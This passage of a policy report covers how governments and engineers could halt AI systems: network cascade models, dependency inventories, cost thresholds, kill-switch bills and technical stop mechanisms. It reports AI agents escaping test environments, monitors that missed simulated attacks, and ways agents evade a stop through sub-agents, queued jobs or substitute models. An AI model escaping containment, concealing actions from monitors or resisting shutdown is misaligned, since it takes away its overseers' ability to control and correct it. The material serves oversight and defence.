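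Coupling between networks can also protect against large cascades of failure. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) modelled overload as grains of sand falling on random nodes. A node that holds too many grains topples and passes them to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. Raising the share of nodes linked to a second network from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a very large cascade in the first network by 70%, because the second network absorbed some of the excess.

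Beyond a certain point, more links made things worse, because overloads that began in the neighbouring network could spread across and the larger combined system held more sand to feed a cascade. The biggest cascades across both networks together also grew, so two operators who each made their own grid safer could make the combined system less safe.

Korkali and colleagues, including Hines from the earlier study, studied a power grid coupled to a control network. They modelled the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and tested three versions of the coupling. In the first, a power node shuts down as soon as its communication node fails, and more coupling made the grid more fragile. In the second, communication nodes have perfect batteries, so they keep working when the power fails. In the third, they become more likely to fail as the local blackout gets worse. More coupling made the grid more robust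 in both the second and third versions, because the control centre could detect an overload and relieve it before it spread.

The difference is what a power node does when it loses contact. In the first version it stops, and in the other two it carries on under local control. The researchers consider the first version far from industry practice, which is also a fair criticism of Buldyrev and colleagues' model, since it makes the same assumption. Industry has no settled practice for what happens when a service loses contact with an AI agent. Engineers at a grid operator can keep working, with less help, if they lose an agent that only gives advice. But if a bank's payment system needs an agent's approval for every transfer, payments stop when the agent does. A planner has to find out whether each service would continue or stop, which the number of links alone won't show.

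A halt also starts differently from the failures in all these models, where researchers mostly remove nodes at random or begin with a single overload. A provider's halt hits every sector at once, and neighbours that would normally absorb the extra work may have lost the same AI model. Results based on random failures therefore probably underestimate the damage from a halt, even where the rest of the model fits.

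### What an inventory has to record

An inventory of AI use needs enough detail for someone to decide, within minutes, what a particular halt would do. For the hospital's supply agent from the first section, the entries might look like this:

| What to record | Invented entry for the supply agent |
|---|---|
| Task and volume | Orders routine supplies for 40 wards, about 300 orders a night |
| Model and version | One named model, with the version fixed since March |
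| Provider and resellers | A stock-control company, which buys access through a gateway, which buys it from the provider |
| Cloud and location | One cloud company, one region |
| Permissions | Reads stock records; places orders up to a spending limit |
| Effect of a sudden stop | No new orders; orders already placed still arrive |
| Fallback | A clerk with a fixed reordering rule, last tried in May |
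| Tolerable time without it | Four days for gloves, two for saline |

The model's name and version matter because a halt may cover one model and leave another from the same provider running, as happened in June. The cloud matters because someone may stop the machines a model runs on rather than the model itself. Permissions show which agents could leave work half done. The effect of a sudden stop matters because it distinguished the fragile version of the Polish grid from the robust ones.

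The Swiss operators lacked an entry for the tolerable time. It has to apply to the service, not the software, because a ward can manage without the agent for as long as the saline lasts. The tolerable time also depends on the fallback, so the inventory needs the date someone last tried the fallback.

With such inventories, a regulator could estimate the direct losses that go into the inoperability equation. Suppose agents handle 50% of payments, the provider supplies 50% of those agents, and 80% of the affected payments have no working fallback. The direct loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20, the figure in the worked example. If banks prepared enough fallbacks to reduce the 80% to 40%, the direct loss would fall to 10%. In the example, the total loss would then fall from 26.5% to 15.7% in payments and from 42.1% to 37.6% in logistics, even though the logistics companies had prepared nothing.

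An inventory also makes a narrower halt possible. To spare emergency departments, officials need a list of those departments' accounts, like the approved list for Mythos 5, before the halt starts.

### Dependence that suppliers hide

A company can list the systems it bought as AI, but it has more trouble identifying AI that arrived later, such as an agent added in an update to its payroll software. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes an AI supply chain that includes training data, model weights, software libraries, inference services, hardware, cloud companies and update channels. A fault or attack anywhere in this chain can hit organisations that have no dealings with one another. *SoK* also warns that such failures can spread along paths that models of physical interdependency don't show.

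Thapa and colleagues also describe "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or records. For example, an engineer at a water company might paste fault reports into a public chatbot to work out which pump to check. The company's inventory would list no AI in maintenance, and its managers would learn about the chatbot when it is shut down and repairs slow.

Technical checks find only some dependencies on AI. A deployer's network logs record its own programs' requests to an AI provider, but not requests that a supplier's servers send on the deployer's behalf. The supplier may regard its choice of model as a trade secret, or switch models from week to week according to price. Its contract may guarantee the service's availability without mentioning AI.

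The most dangerous result is a backup that fails along with the system it is meant to replace. A hospital might buy a diagnostic assistant from one company and a backup from another, and find out during a halt that both run on the same model. For this reason Thapa and colleagues recommend dependency mapping and an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, data and other components inside a product. The hospital could then find the shared model by comparing the two products' lists, provided that both suppliers kept them up to date.

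### Concentration and the registers that exist

The fewer providers there are, the more services one halt would reach. The British finance survey measured concentration among cloud companies, which doesn't show how many firms share a model. A cloud may host models from several providers, and a provider may offer the same model on several clouds, as happened with Fable 5. A firm that runs one model on three clouds still loses it if the provider withdraws it from all three. Concentration among models is harder to measure because much of the use passes through resellers and other companies' software.

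Financial regulators have come closest to requiring the inventory described above. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors, how easily the firm could replace the supplier, and how soon the function must be running again. A properly completed register contains most of what a halt planner needs, but not which AI model a service uses or what permissions the model has.

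In November 2025 European supervisors used these registers to designate 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

British rules require banks and insurers to first identify their important services, then map the people, technology and suppliers behind each one and set the longest disruption to it that they could tolerate. A firm that follows these rules should already have a limit on how long its payments can be disrupted, but it may not have one for the AI agent used in those payments.

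Outside finance, the duties are weaker. US federal agencies must compile yearly inventories of their own uses of AI, but these don't cover private hospitals or utilities. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires hospitals and energy companies to manage risks from their suppliers, but does not require them to keep a comparable register. An official who needed to find out quickly which hospitals rely on a particular model would probably have to start with the provider's customer list, and for many hospitals that list would contain only the name of a reseller.

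## Who may order a halt, and on what evidence

Officials can use an inventory of AI use to estimate the damage a halt would do. They still have to weigh that damage against a harm that may never occur, and they need legal authority to act on their decision. The EU can already require a provider to withdraw a model from its market. American officials have had to improvise, as they did with an export rule in June, and legislators are arguing over who should hold a dedicated power to shut AI down.

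### Weighing a halt against the harm

The inequality in the first section began with an expected harm, which officials have to work out from less certain parts. Let p be the chance that the harm happens if the system keeps running, H the full size of that harm, and r the share of it that a halt would avert. A halt is worth its price when

p × r × H > cost of stopping + cost of restarting

Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm would be $200 billion, a halt would avert 60% of it, and stopping and restarting would cost $4 billion. A halt is then justified if the probability of harm is above 4 / (0.6 × 200), or 3.3%. At that threshold, about 29 out of 30 halts would prove unnecessary, but officials would still have been right to order all 30. The threshold changes a lot when the inputs change.

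| Change to the example | Chance of harm that justifies a halt |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| Total cost falls to $2 billion | 1.7% |
| The halt averts only 20% of the harm | 10% |
| The harm would be $20 billion | 33% |

The share of harm that a halt would avert is easy to overestimate. It is smaller if copies of an open-weight model keep running elsewhere, or if an agent has already planted malicious software that can run on its own.

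Officials will rarely know p. If two equally credible teams of experts put it at 1% and 9%, the average is 5%, which favours a halt. But the disagreement is also a reason to find out more, and the formula leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose a day's investigation would settle the question. Halting at once costs $4 billion whether or not the threat is real. If officials wait and the threat proves real, they pay the $4 billion a day later and also lose part of the $120 billion that a prompt halt would have saved. If they lose a fifth of it, or $24 billion, the expected cost of waiting is 5% of $28 billion, or $1.4 billion. Waiting is the better choice unless the delay would lose more than about 63% of the $120 billion.

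A short halt during the investigation may be better still. If a one-day halt costs $0.5 billion, including the restart, the expected cost is about $0.7 billion, because officials pay the full $4 billion only if the threat is real. If restarting is so difficult that even one day costs $3 billion, the expected cost rises to about $3 billion, and officials should wait for the investigation's results before halting. Cheaper restarts therefore make it easier to justify a halt while the threat is still being investigated.

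The formula can include lives only if someone assigns them a dollar value, and they belong on both sides, since a halt in hospitals may itself kill patients. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill that followed the Hugging Face incident, treats ten deaths and $100 million of damage as equivalent triggers, which implies about $10 million per death. The formula also adds together losses to different people, and a provider that would bear only part of the harm will favour keeping the system running.

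### Automatic halts in stock markets

Fixing the trigger in advance is one way to keep interested parties out of the decision. US stock exchanges have done this since the crash of 1987. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. In the last 35 minutes of the trading day, only the 20% threshold applies. The index fell 7% on four days in March 2020 but did not reach 13% on any of them.

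After a trading halt, a stock exchange resumes trading through an auction. During the halt, traders enter and cancel orders while the exchange publishes the price those orders imply, so traders can see the demand that has built up before any trades take place. Trading then reopens at the single price that allows the most shares to change hands. An AI provider might similarly ask customers how much work they have waiting before it reconnects them.

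China's stock-market circuit breaker lasted four days. Under the rule, which took effect on 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Chinese share prices often moved by several per cent in a day, and the two thresholds were close together. The index reached both on the first day, and again within half an hour of the opening on 7 January. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

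The regulators blamed what economists call the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt stops them and so trigger the halt. The evidence for it is mixed. The finance researchers Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders sped up their trades as a market-wide halt approached in October 1997. Hui Chen and colleagues used a mathematical model to show how a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile near its own threshold. But a working group of exchanges and trading firms that reviewed the March 2020 halts found no significant rush. The effect is hard to test because such halts are rare and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without the rule.

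A similar rush could happen with AI. A bank that expected a halt might hurry its agents through a day's payments in an hour, leaving more payments half finished when the halt came. This is a reason to set thresholds well outside ordinary fluctuations, and to set the threshold for a long halt far beyond the one for a brief halt.

AI also lacks a single public number like a share index. A provider could count unauthorised actions per hour or failed stop commands, but outsiders would have to trust its count. A market halt can end on a timer because the pause itself helps by giving traders time to think, but a faulty model will still be faulty after 15 minutes. For AI, a timer would work better as a deadline for someone to decide whether to continue the halt.

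AI companies already set some triggers for themselves. In a frontier safety policy, a developer commits to specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Most of these triggers depend on tests of what a model can do, and few on incidents after its release. Companies can also withdraw them easily. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve the problem alone. A stock exchange, by contrast, needs its regulator's approval to abandon its circuit breaker.

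### What companies can stop without a new law

Companies can already halt their own systems. Google did so on a small scale in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after complaints about the results. Some companies that buy AI now write terms resembling a kill switch into their supplier contracts, according to TechTarget.

A government needs good information as well as authority to overrule a company. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what officials have to establish before they issue an order: where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to verify that it worked. A cloud or network company may control the intervention, rather than the model's developer. Stopping an agent that has escaped its operator's notice may require several companies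 to act together, so an order that names only the developer could miss the companies able to carry it out.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. An order could follow once the Secretary determined that one of these had occurred outside structured testing:

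- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second item requires actual harm, so the Secretary could order a halt before harm occurs, but something on the list must already have happened. If researchers found a serious vulnerability before anyone exploited it, the Secretary could not order a halt, however high p was. The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's decision.

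It is doubtful that the bill answers both of the summer's incidents, although Lieu's office presents it that way in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In June, officials were worried about what foreign intelligence services might do with Claude, and nobody had shown that the model had done anything on the list. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government's lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, its main example of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

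The bill applies to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. It covers a company only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company need not have developed the model, so a large cloud reseller might qualify. Read literally, the revenue requirement excludes a model in its first months on sale, as Fable 5 was in June, because it earned nothing the year before. The Secretary could change these definitions by rule.

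The Secretary's action would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could range from suspending one account to stopping inference altogether. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (its trained parameters) and activity records, tell users as far as practicable how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. Government inspectors would then check the company's compliance.

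A different part of the bill covers gentler measures. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary must consider requiring them to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. While writing these rules, the Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The clause on emergency orders contains no such duty, although the requirement of proportionality might cover it.

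A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A provider that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

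Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which seems too long for an emergency power because most of the preventable harm might have happened by then. California already requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's voluntary code for providers allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to Zhang and colleagues.

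### Where the American proposals stand

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when every unfinished bill lapses. If it doesn't pass, he will be in a better position to try again. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, and they will control the House from January.

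On 16 September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would require companies to have a kill switch for rogue AI. Fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it, saying that Congress should first hear from the industry and debate how to regulate it, Fox News reports in *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy said that his party had no appetite to act. Senators had predicted as much the day before, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). Other proposals to require kill switches include Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Tom Kean, according to Feldgoise and colleagues.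 Neither has become law.

California may move sooner. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which asked a group of experts, among other things, how companies and the state could ensure that dangerous models can be shut down. Their advice led to a state report on 18 November, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The report recommends that developers prepare independently verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January, so a new governor and the legislature will decide whether to act on the recommendations.

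Congress could also limit what states may do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new duties in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That wording doesn't mention shutdowns, but without incident reports a state would find it harder to know when to order one. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, though Broadband Breakfast reports that no new bill text has followed.

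### Britain, the European Union and China

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government switch off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. Switching off a data centre would stop models whose developers refuse to cooperate, but it would also stop everything else on the same machines. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch by mid-September.

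The EU has the strongest power in force. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it when this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also demand safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article suits a dispute over a dangerous product better than a fast-moving incident, because it sets no deadline for a withdrawal and requires no plan for the services that use the model.

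China treats AI incidents as part of general emergency planning. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued non-binding guidelines for providers of generative AI that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues add their own proposal to suspend access to critically dangerous models during the response phase.

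Chinese regulators have nevertheless restricted an agent that was already in wide use. Early in 2026, many technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. China's computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand its users and delete emails or essential business data. Central regulators then restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Because anyone can run open-source software, the regulators applied the restrictions to deployers instead of a provider. Such restrictions work where the state already directs the deployers, but would be much harder to enforce on private users.

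### Rules for stopping and none for starting again

Legislators have put much more thought into the stop than into the return.

| Power | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides | End date or condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | None |
| California's recommendations | Not yet law | The state | None announced |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission | None after withdrawal; the provider can offer commitments beforehand |
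| China's TC260 guidelines | Issued, not binding | Mainly the provider | A review afterwards, but no test for restarting |

The AI Kill Switch Act contains some of what a restart needs. Preserved weights leave a model to bring back, preserved records help investigators find out what went wrong, and a backup system allows more time. But no clause makes an order expire or requires the Secretary to name the condition that would end it, so a halt continues until the Secretary lifts it or a court intervenes. Anthropic faced the same problem in June, when officials gave conflicting accounts of what would satisfy them.

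Article 93 comes closest to providing a way to end a halt by agreement. Before requiring any measure, the Commission may open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. That may prevent a halt, but the article sets out no similar procedure for a model already off the market. In China, the recovery phase consists of assessing the response after the emergency has passed. Zhang and colleagues suggest updating safety policies, holding regular exercises and investigating without assigning blame. These steps would help more with the next emergency than with restarting after the present one.

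Two additions to the American bill would fill most of the gap. It could make an order lapse after a few days unless the Secretary renewed it with written reasons, and it could require every order to state what evidence would end it. However, a dangerous system might come back because officials missed a deadline. For an adversarial incident, the law could require a court or a second official to review the order at the deadline, and keep the system off until they decided.

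### Abuse, error and lost business

An official who can switch off a company's main product has enormous leverage over that company. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for required consultations, a report to Congress and judicial review, but these safeguards are weaker than they look because the company's first appeal goes to the official who issued the order and the report to Congress has no deadline.

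Still, governments without a dedicated power to order a halt may use a law written for another purpose. Lieu's office describes the June shutdown as an awkward use of an export law. Compared with the private letter Anthropic received, the bill would at least define the incidents that justify an order and give the company a timetable for contesting it. A narrow statute with an expiry date is probably less open to abuse than leaving officials to improvise.

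Mistaken and forged orders are a more practical worry. T. J. Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports a shutdown law in principle but told Computer Weekly that nobody had settled what happens "when a false alarm takes down something critical". He also expects criminals to steal the switch, hold it for ransom or forge an order. Gradual measures and good fallbacks would limit the damage from a false alarm, but forgery needs a separate remedy. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the government to verify that a company obeyed an order but doesn't require the company to verify that the order was genuine. A provider could require two named officials to confirm an order over a channel agreed in advance, which would take minutes.

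Marlin's other objections are that a halt can't undo what an agent has already done, and that no American order reaches criminals who run open or foreign models. DW adds that even a successful bill would depend on private companies' cooperation. These limits lower r, but the power still has some use because many deployers rely on the same few large providers, which a government can reach, at least in their home country.

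Opponents also fear that a shutdown power would hold back American companies. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. The contract terms that TechTarget describes give this some support, because they show buyers asking for a way to stop. But those buyers want to control the switch themselves. Since the June order cut off every user abroad, a foreign hospital may prefer a provider that Washington cannot shut down.

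## How to stop running agents without leaving damage

Once someone with authority has ordered a halt, engineers have to choose where to stop the agents. Whichever point they choose, they will probably stop some work that should continue and miss some agents that should stop. They also have to find the tasks that agents left half done, and choose a safer state than "off" for machines such as driverless cars.

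### Six places to stop an agent

Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort kill switches by "intervention level", from the hardware that runs a model to the networks that connect it to the world. The table applies this idea to six levels. The speeds are rough estimates, measured from when someone has decided to act and knows which machines or accounts to act on.

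| Level | Who holds the control | How fast it acts | What else it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and power | Data-centre operator | Seconds to minutes | Everything else on the same machines | Copies in other data centres |
| Cloud account | Cloud company | Minutes | The customer's other software in that account | The same model on another cloud |
| Model access | Provider or reseller | Seconds to minutes | Harmless uses of the same model | Open-weight copies; actions already taken |
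| Agent software | Deployer | Seconds, if the program checks for a stop signal | Little | Sub-agents and scheduled jobs elsewhere |
| Credentials | Deployer and the services that accept them | Seconds to hours | Other programs that share the credential | Requests already accepted; credentials nobody listed |
| Network | Deployer or internet provider | Seconds to minutes | Other traffic to and from the same addresses | Agents that have another route |

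Most levels allow both narrow and broad actions. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network engineer can block one address or thousands. Narrow actions do less collateral damage, but someone must know exactly which chip or address the agent is using.

Cutting the power works best against large sites. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutting down AI systems that run only in data centres as fairly simple. Remote control of individual chips is much less advanced. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would stop them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports the think tank's view that versions of this technology exist but need better protection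 against tampering. Barnett and colleagues put such controls in their lowest category of readiness.

Withdrawing access to a model can stop the most agents with one action, but it leaves each agent's own program running. If that program has a list of substitute models, it can switch to one within seconds. Switching helps if the first model was faulty, but if criminals have taken control of the agent, the substitute may carry out their instructions.

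Revoking an agent's credentials may not end its access immediately. Many services check when an access token expires but don't check with the issuer whether it is still valid. An agent with a one-hour token may therefore keep its access for up to an hour after someone revokes the token. Tokens that expire after five minutes shorten the delay, but then a brief fault in the system that renews them will also stop agents that are working properly.

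### Why two measures may miss the same agents

Suppose officials need to stop a million agents. A provider cuts off access to its model, which stops 99% of them and leaves 10,000 running. Deployers also revoke credentials, which on its own would stop 90% of the million. If the two measures miss agents independently, revocation stops 90% of the remaining 10,000, and 1,000 agents keep running.

The two methods' failures may not be independent. Revocation misses 100,000 of the million agents, and the provider misses 10,000. All, some or none of those 10,000 could be among the 100,000, so anywhere from zero to 10,000 agents could still be running.

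The number is likely to be above 1,000, because some agents are hard to reach by either route. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't need the provider. If its agents also use accounts that the company issued itself, no outsider can revoke them. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 agents are like this and revocation stops 90% of the other 4,000. Then 6,400 agents keep running. A third measure would help only if it reached those 6,000, for example through a direct request to the companies that run them.

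Cutting off a region's internet or electricity would reach some agents, but it would do enormous harm to everyone else. Hospitals, payment systems and emergency calls depend on the same networks, and so do the engineers managing the halt. Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the power grid as a last resort against AI that has spread to personal computers, but they doubt that stopping such a system is technically feasible.

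### The stopping systems that companies built in 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes the monitoring the company has since expanded. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

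OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects something worrying. Staff then have the 30 minutes described earlier to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could run for about an hour before anyone has to pause it. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

An automatic shutdown failed on 20 September 2026, after an OpenAI research model found a way out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). When the shutdown then failed, the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, so nearly 90% of the delay came after a person had seen the alert.

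Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training for a second time within days because the improvements it had made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient. The company's long-term goal is for severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. September's failure is a good reason to keep a manual stop as well, and to give the person on duty the means and permission to use it.

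Outsiders often can't tell who has permission to stop an AI system. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish, along with related documents and laws. They found someone authorised to expand the use of an AI system inside the company, but no one named as having the authority to pause, restrict or reroute it. The companies may have given someone that authority without publishing it. The researchers also warn that a correct decision to stop can become useless if monitoring and intervention take too long.

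OpenAI uses a similar monitor on customers' tasks in Astra, its newest family of models. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. But a task sent through the interface for other companies' programs stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. A hospital's supply agent would probably use that interface, so it could stop halfway through an order at 3 am with nobody watching. The hospital needs an alarm for this even if no official orders a halt.

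An automatic stop also depends on the monitor that triggers it. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, for a report on the risks of its older model Claude Opus 4.6. Axios reports that the monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of the others.

Deployers can also buy or build their own controls. MuleSoft, a Salesforce-owned software company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and then block the agent's credentials. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) has introduced a switch that controls access to AI models and plans to build on it to contain agents in a coordinated way. These descriptions come from the vendors themselves. Neither product can stop agents that the deployer has not connected to it.

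In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested simpler controls that a company can write itself: an outside stop switch, a spending limit, a pause that waits for a person's approval, and a check for agents stuck in a loop. He recommends controls that "fail closed", so that agents stop if the control itself breaks. Failing closed is sensible for an agent that orders gloves, but if a hundred agents check one shared switch, a fault in that switch halts all of them, and some may have no safe way to stop.

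### Sub-agents and jobs that outlive the agent

A lead agent often divides its work among other agents. The hospital's supply agent might ask one sub-agent to compare prices, ask another to reserve stock with a wholesaler, and schedule a final check for 6 am. If an engineer stops the lead agent at midnight, the sub-agents may keep working and the 6 am job may still start, because each runs as a separate program, possibly on another company's machines.

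*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of how an engineer could easily be misled into thinking an agent has stopped. The agent reserves something with an outside service and leaves a message in a queue for a remote worker. The engineer then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and sees its program close. But the message is already in the queue, so the remote worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

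Stopping every program the agent ever used would do too much, because the remote worker might also be working for another hospital. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing permissions across organisations, therefore cancels a particular act of delegation rather than a whole credential or everything below it. An agent keeps running if it still has valid permission from someone else, but has to stop once it has lost all its permissions, even if another organisation runs it.

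How far a stop reaches also depends on who runs the agents. A company that runs all of them can stop them all, at least in principle. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), points out that companies lose this ability when they deploy agents into a shared environment. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. A hospital whose agent has delegated work to a wholesaler's agent would need an agreement with the wholesaler for the stop to reach that agent too.

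### How to confirm a halt

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. Every task carries a reference to the permission behind it, and the permission has a version number. In simplified form, the halt then has four steps:

1. The controller retires the current version, so that nobody can issue new work under it.
2. Every service that can take a consequential action, such as a bank or a wholesaler, starts refusing requests that rely on the retired version.
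3. Each service reports which requests it accepted before it began refusing them, and which messages it sent to or received from the others.
4. The controller matches the messages. If one service sent a message that no other has accounted for, something may still be on its way.

The last step matters because two services can each correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. The procedure ends in one of three verdicts: the work has stopped, it hasn't, or nobody can tell. If a service doesn't answer, the verdict stays "nobody can tell" however long the controller waits.

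In tests, a scheduled action still went ahead in both runs after the task was cancelled, and also when the permission was retired without step 2. When the services also refused old requests, they blocked the action every time, even after a restart. The tests show that the logic works, but they used no real outside services, and banks and wholesalers would have to install the checks before anyone could use it in a halt. Until then, the correct verdict for many agents will be "nobody can tell", and a cautious controller would treat those agents as running.

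In a very large halt, engineers can check a random sample of agents instead of every one. If they check about 3,000 out of a million and find none running, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1,000 of the million are still running. But they can only sample from a list, and the agents missing from that list are the ones most likely to have missed the stop command.

### An agent stopped between paying and recording

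Suppose the supply agent pays a wholesaler £8,000 and then stops two seconds before it would have recorded the payment in the hospital's accounts. The money has gone, but the accounts show an unpaid invoice. When the agent restarts, or when a clerk takes over in the morning, the hospital may pay again.

A checkpoint is a saved record of a task's progress from which the agent can continue. It isn't enough by itself, because the last checkpoint before the stop can show an invoice as unpaid when the payment has already gone through. A better program saves a note before it acts, such as "about to pay this invoice, reference 4471", and sends the same reference to the bank. After a restart, the program checks with the bank whether payment 4471 went through and continues from there. If the bank also refuses to process one reference twice, a second attempt does no harm even if the program skips that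 check.

Databases offer a stronger guarantee, the all-or-nothing transaction, which groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. If the hospital kept its budget and its payment records in one database, a transaction could prevent a sudden stop from leaving one updated without the other. But the payment itself happens at the bank, which is unlikely to lock its accounts while it waits for a customer's software to confirm.

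For tasks that take a long time or cross several systems, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser arrangement in *Sagas* (1987): a series of small transactions, each paired with a compensating action that cancels its effect as far as possible. If the series can't finish, the software performs the compensating actions in reverse order.

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Set aside money in the budget | Release the money |
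| Place the order | Cancel the order |
| Pay the wholesaler | Request a refund |
| Record the payment | Enter a correction |

If a halt comes after the payment, the software requests a refund, cancels the order and releases the money. It could instead record the payment and leave the order in place, which is better if the order was correct and the wards need the gloves.

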